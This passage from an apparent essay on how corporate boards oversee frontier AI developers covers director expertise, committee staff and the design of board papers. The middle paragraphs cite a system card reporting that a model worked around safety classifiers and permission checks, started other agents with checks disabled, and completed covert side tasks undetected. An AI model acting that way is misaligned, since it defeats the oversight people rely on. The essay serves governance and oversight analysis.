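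Financial expertise didn't make bank boards more cautious about risk. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) compared US banks by the share of independent directors with financial expertise. Banks with a larger share took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis and did worse during it. The experts may have encouraged management to take risks because they understood that stockholders profit from risk while others bear some of the losses. Or ambitious banks may have recruited more financial experts.

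The evidence on technology is thinner. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2016) found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year. These committees may detect and disclose more breaches, or boards may set them up at companies that were already targets. The link weakened as committees became more established, and share prices fell less after an outside attack at companies that had a committee.

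The number of directors with relevant expertise may matter too. In *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board*, Weill, Apel and colleagues (2019) found that large US listed companies had faster revenue growth and higher returns on assets when at least three directors had digital experience. One or two such directors made no clear difference. Successful technology companies naturally have more of these directors, so the result is little evidence of cause, and the study measured financial performance rather than safety.

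None of these studies can show whether an AI expert on a developer's board makes a dangerous release less likely, because there are too few frontier developers to compare and the outcomes that matter most are rare. The studies do suggest that a board should look for people who know about dangerous capabilities in particular, appoint more than one, and ask candidates how much risk they think the public should bear.

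### One expert, several or none

Some people worry that a lone expert makes the other directors passive. They defer to the expert on difficult papers, and discussion ends once the expert is satisfied, so management has to convince only one person. That person may also have worked with the executives or share assumptions common among AI researchers, and no other director would notice.

Between about 1999 and 2015, the British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. Software faults had caused many of the shortfalls. Pantelides gives the board's lack of technical literacy as one reason the prosecutions continued. Alice Perkins, a former chair, told the public inquiry that on IT matters she "didn't have the same instincts" as on subjects she knew.

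Directors with little experience of a subject often don't realise what they have missed. For example, the September system card reports that Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting other agents with those checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A director with any experience of monitoring would ask how many cases there were, because even a rate just below 0.01% would mean almost 10,000 cases in 100 million completions.

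According to the same summary, monitoring found no instances of sandbagging or long-term deception, but the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. A careful lawyer could notice that the second finding weakens the first. An expert could also ask what share of the covert tasks the monitor missed, and whether staff use the same monitor on the company's own work.

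So a board needs experts, but the other members are less likely to defer to them if there are at least two, because they will hear the experts disagree. Kolter has worked on breaking safeguards and Christiano on alignment, so they may well weigh the same evidence differently. The chair can also ask the least technical member to speak first and the experts to explain what result would change their minds. If the other members can't follow the explanation, they shouldn't vote to approve the release yet.

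### Staff, advisers, longer hours and shorter papers

Giving the committee its own staff would add the most capacity for the least disruption. One full-time analyst works about 1,800 hours a year, as much as six directors at 300 hours each. An analyst could read every card in full, compare it with the previous one, follow up on unanswered questions and talk to the people who ran the tests. Internal audit could do part of this, but it also has to check the rest of the company's controls. The committee should hire its analysts and decide their pay, since an analyst on loan from the safety team would be reviewing colleagues. The analysts would also need instructions to pass on employees' objections unedited.

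Paid advisers are more useful for a sudden burst of work. OpenAI's provisional and final findings on Astra's cyber capabilities were 25 days apart. A committee that started looking for an independent expert after the provisional findings might have spent half that time on contracts and security checks. It could keep two or three advisers on contract, with access already in place. Most people with the right knowledge have worked for a developer or might want to, so the committee should ask about such ties and avoid using the same adviser for every model.

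Directors could also work more. At 20 hours a week for 48 weeks, a director would work 960 hours a year, more than three times the usual figure. Neither Kolter nor Narasimhan could do that without giving up most of his present job. Retired people have the time, but knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Sikora warns that raising directors' hours beyond a certain point leads people to question their independence, because someone who works for a company half the week and depends on its fees starts to resemble an employee. A single fixed term with no reappointment would reduce that problem, as would having the OpenAI Foundation or the LTBT set and pay the fee.

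Probably only one member, ideally the chair, would need to work close to full time. The others could keep their jobs and outside perspective. But that member would then know far more than the others, and the problem of deference would return unless the committee also had staff who answered to all its members.

Shortening board papers takes little effort, and many companies are already trying it. Governance Intelligence describes teams that add executive summaries, cut slides and move reference material from the main papers to an online portal. This helps only if the main papers keep what directors need to see. Pantelides found that 42% of directors thought management wasn't upfront enough about bad news in its briefing notes. A strict page limit gives an optimistic executive an excuse to move that news to the portal.

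A safety committee could set the format of management's summaries itself. For each new model, management would have four pages to explain its decision, the results that had changed since the last model and the main reasons the decision might be wrong. Staff who disagreed would write a fifth page in their own words, and directors would receive that page blank if nobody disagreed. If there were seven releases in six months, directors would have 35 pages to read, which would take little more than an hour. To check that the summaries were fair, the committee's staff could choose one release in four, after management had submitted its pages, and give directors a list of the evidence that the four pages had left out.
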